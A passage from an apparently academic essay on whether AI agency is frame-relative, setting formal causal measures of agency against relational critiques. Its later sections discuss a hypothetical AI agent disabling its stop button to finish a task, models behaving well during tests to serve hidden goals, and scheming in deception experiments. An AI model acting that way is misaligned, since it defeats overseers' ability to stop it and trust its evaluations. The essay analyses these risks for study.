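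But adding the designers doesn't spread agency evenly over the relations between designers and thermostat. In the most detailed model, which includes the blueprint, the test identifies the blueprint as the decision, and so as the place where the adapting happens. Within a given frame, Kenton and colleagues locate agency and MacDermott and colleagues quantify it, although Timaite and Castelle say that it is not "locatable and/or quantifiable". Either answer can also turn out to be wrong. For example, if the mouse keeps going right after it has had time to learn that the cheese is on the left, that is evidence against the hypothesis that it wants the cheese and chooses well.

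The example of the anaesthetised patient shows that much of Suchman's view is compatible with this. If the patient's blood oxygen falls before the operation, the body responds by breathing harder. If it falls during the operation, the body may no longer respond, and the anaesthetist turns up the oxygen. What adjusts to the fall differs between stages, but an investigator can identify it at each one. The ability to keep the patient alive depends on the whole arrangement, just as a key's ability to open a door depends on the lock, but one can still test which key opens the door.

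The relations in the formal models are also causal, whereas Timaite and Castelle require social ones. A mouse can pass Kenton and colleagues' test without anyone praising it, blaming it or owing it anything. To some extent, the two sides use "agency" to mean different things. The formal measures deal mostly with what Timaite and Castelle call flexibility. Timaite and Castelle are right that AI researchers leave out accountability, and they can insist that flexibility without it should not be called agency, but this doesn't imply that flexibility can't increase or be measured.

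Barad's version is harder to compare with the formal results because it concerns what exists before anybody builds a model. A causal model starts with a set of variables and then adds arrows between them, so it assumes that things come before their relations, which Barad rejects. Success with such models therefore can't establish that relations come first. Choosing an agent's boundary also differs from Bohr's choice of apparatus. An experimenter can't set up a fixed and a movable apparatus at once, but she can record a mouse's commands and movements in a single trial, then score that trial both with the leg joint inside the boundary and with it outside. In this respect the mouse is more like the passenger on the train than a particle in a quantum experiment.

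### Where the comparison with velocity breaks down

On a train moving at 200 km/h, a passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h is moving at 205 km/h relative to the track. In general,

$$v_{\text{track}} = v_{\text{train}} + 200.$$

The 200 depends only on the train and the track, so the rule works for every passenger. Nobody knows a comparable rule for agency, and for MEG there can't be one that uses only the score and the two boundaries. Compare the mouse with the faulty joint, which always commands the right move, with a mouse that is perfect in every way. Here are their scores for getting the cheese:

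| Boundary | Mouse with the faulty joint | Perfect mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Joint outside the mouse | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Joint inside the mouse | 0.37 | 0.69 |

Two passengers with the same velocity relative to the train always have the same velocity relative to the track, but these two mice have the same score in one frame and different scores in the other. To find a mouse's score in the other frame, an investigator has to know how that mouse works and calculate the score again.

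Causal abstraction links frames by letting an investigator translate predictions between a detailed model and a simpler one, but it covers only some changes of frame. Abel and colleagues' frames also lack an exact definition, unlike frames in physics.

### What arguments about risk need

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's computers, and the staff can stop it by pressing a button. They worry that it will disable the button to finish its work. Critics might say this worry assumes the software is an agent in itself, whatever the frame, which the formal results don't show.

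The researchers who build the measures can reply that a prediction is enough to justify the worry. An investigator can vary whether the button works, whether the task is finished, and whether stopping would interfere with it. If the software disables the button only when stopping would leave the task unfinished, then "it is trying to finish the task" predicts what it does, and the staff have a reason to be careful. This reply still holds if everything is an agent in some frames. As *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* notes, a constant utility, which fits any behaviour, yields no informative prediction, so it wouldn't help the staff predict what the software will do to the button.

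Moving the boundary doesn't protect the button either, since the software disables the button equally often whether or not we count the software's prompt and tools as part of the agent. Expected harm doesn't depend on where we draw the boundary, provided that everyone counts the same harms. The same is true in Jiang's work of the expected reward of a fixed policy from its usual starting conditions. Similarly, a pedestrian stepping into the road needs to know how fast a car is moving relative to her and doesn't need an absolute velocity.

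That reply works best when the software and its circumstances stay the same. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* mentions a familiar concern in AI safety, that a system with harmful goals might behave well during a test because doing so serves those goals. People who share this concern want to know something about the system that will still hold after the test. Without a conversion rule, a low score in the laboratory doesn't tell them what the score will be once the system has new tools or a different task. Bellot and colleagues' results also show that behaviour in one environment may reveal little about behaviour in another.

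A frame-free fact that the software is an agent wouldn't solve this problem, because the staff still wouldn't know whether its goal is to finish the task, please its users or keep running. They need evidence that it pursues the same outcome across the changes likely to occur in use. Evidence from inside the system could help, though it also depends on choices, such as which activations to read and what to look for in them.

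Timaite and Castelle doubt that safety researchers are discovering goals. In some deception experiments, researchers tell a model that it wants something and then report that it schemes to get it. Timaite and Castelle compare these researchers to Azande witch doctors, who use divination to find the hidden cause of a misfortune. The comparison is fair to the extent that an experiment claims to reveal a goal that the researchers supplied. But the prompt doesn't determine the result of a test with a stop button, since a model told to finish a task may still not interfere with the button. If it does interfere, the harm is just as real when the goal came from the prompt.

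Relational critics want to know who will be held responsible for the damage an AI agent causes, and asking this is compatible with predicting what the agent will do. A man who knows that his dog chases cyclists can predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants to catch them, and being able to predict this makes him more responsible for keeping it on a lead. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite legal scholars who argue that existing rules of vicarious liability, under which one party is liable for what another does, still apply to AI agents. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, people needed to know both what the agents would do next, to prevent another attack, and who had been running them, to decide who should pay for the damage.

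Accountability also affects which tests people run. Suchman argues that drawing boundaries is inevitably political, and companies have an interest in where the boundary goes. A company could test a model without tools, correctly report that it rarely interferes with a stop button, and then sell it with tools that make interference easy. The result would be true in the frame of the test but of little use to the customer, who needs a test of the whole system being sold.
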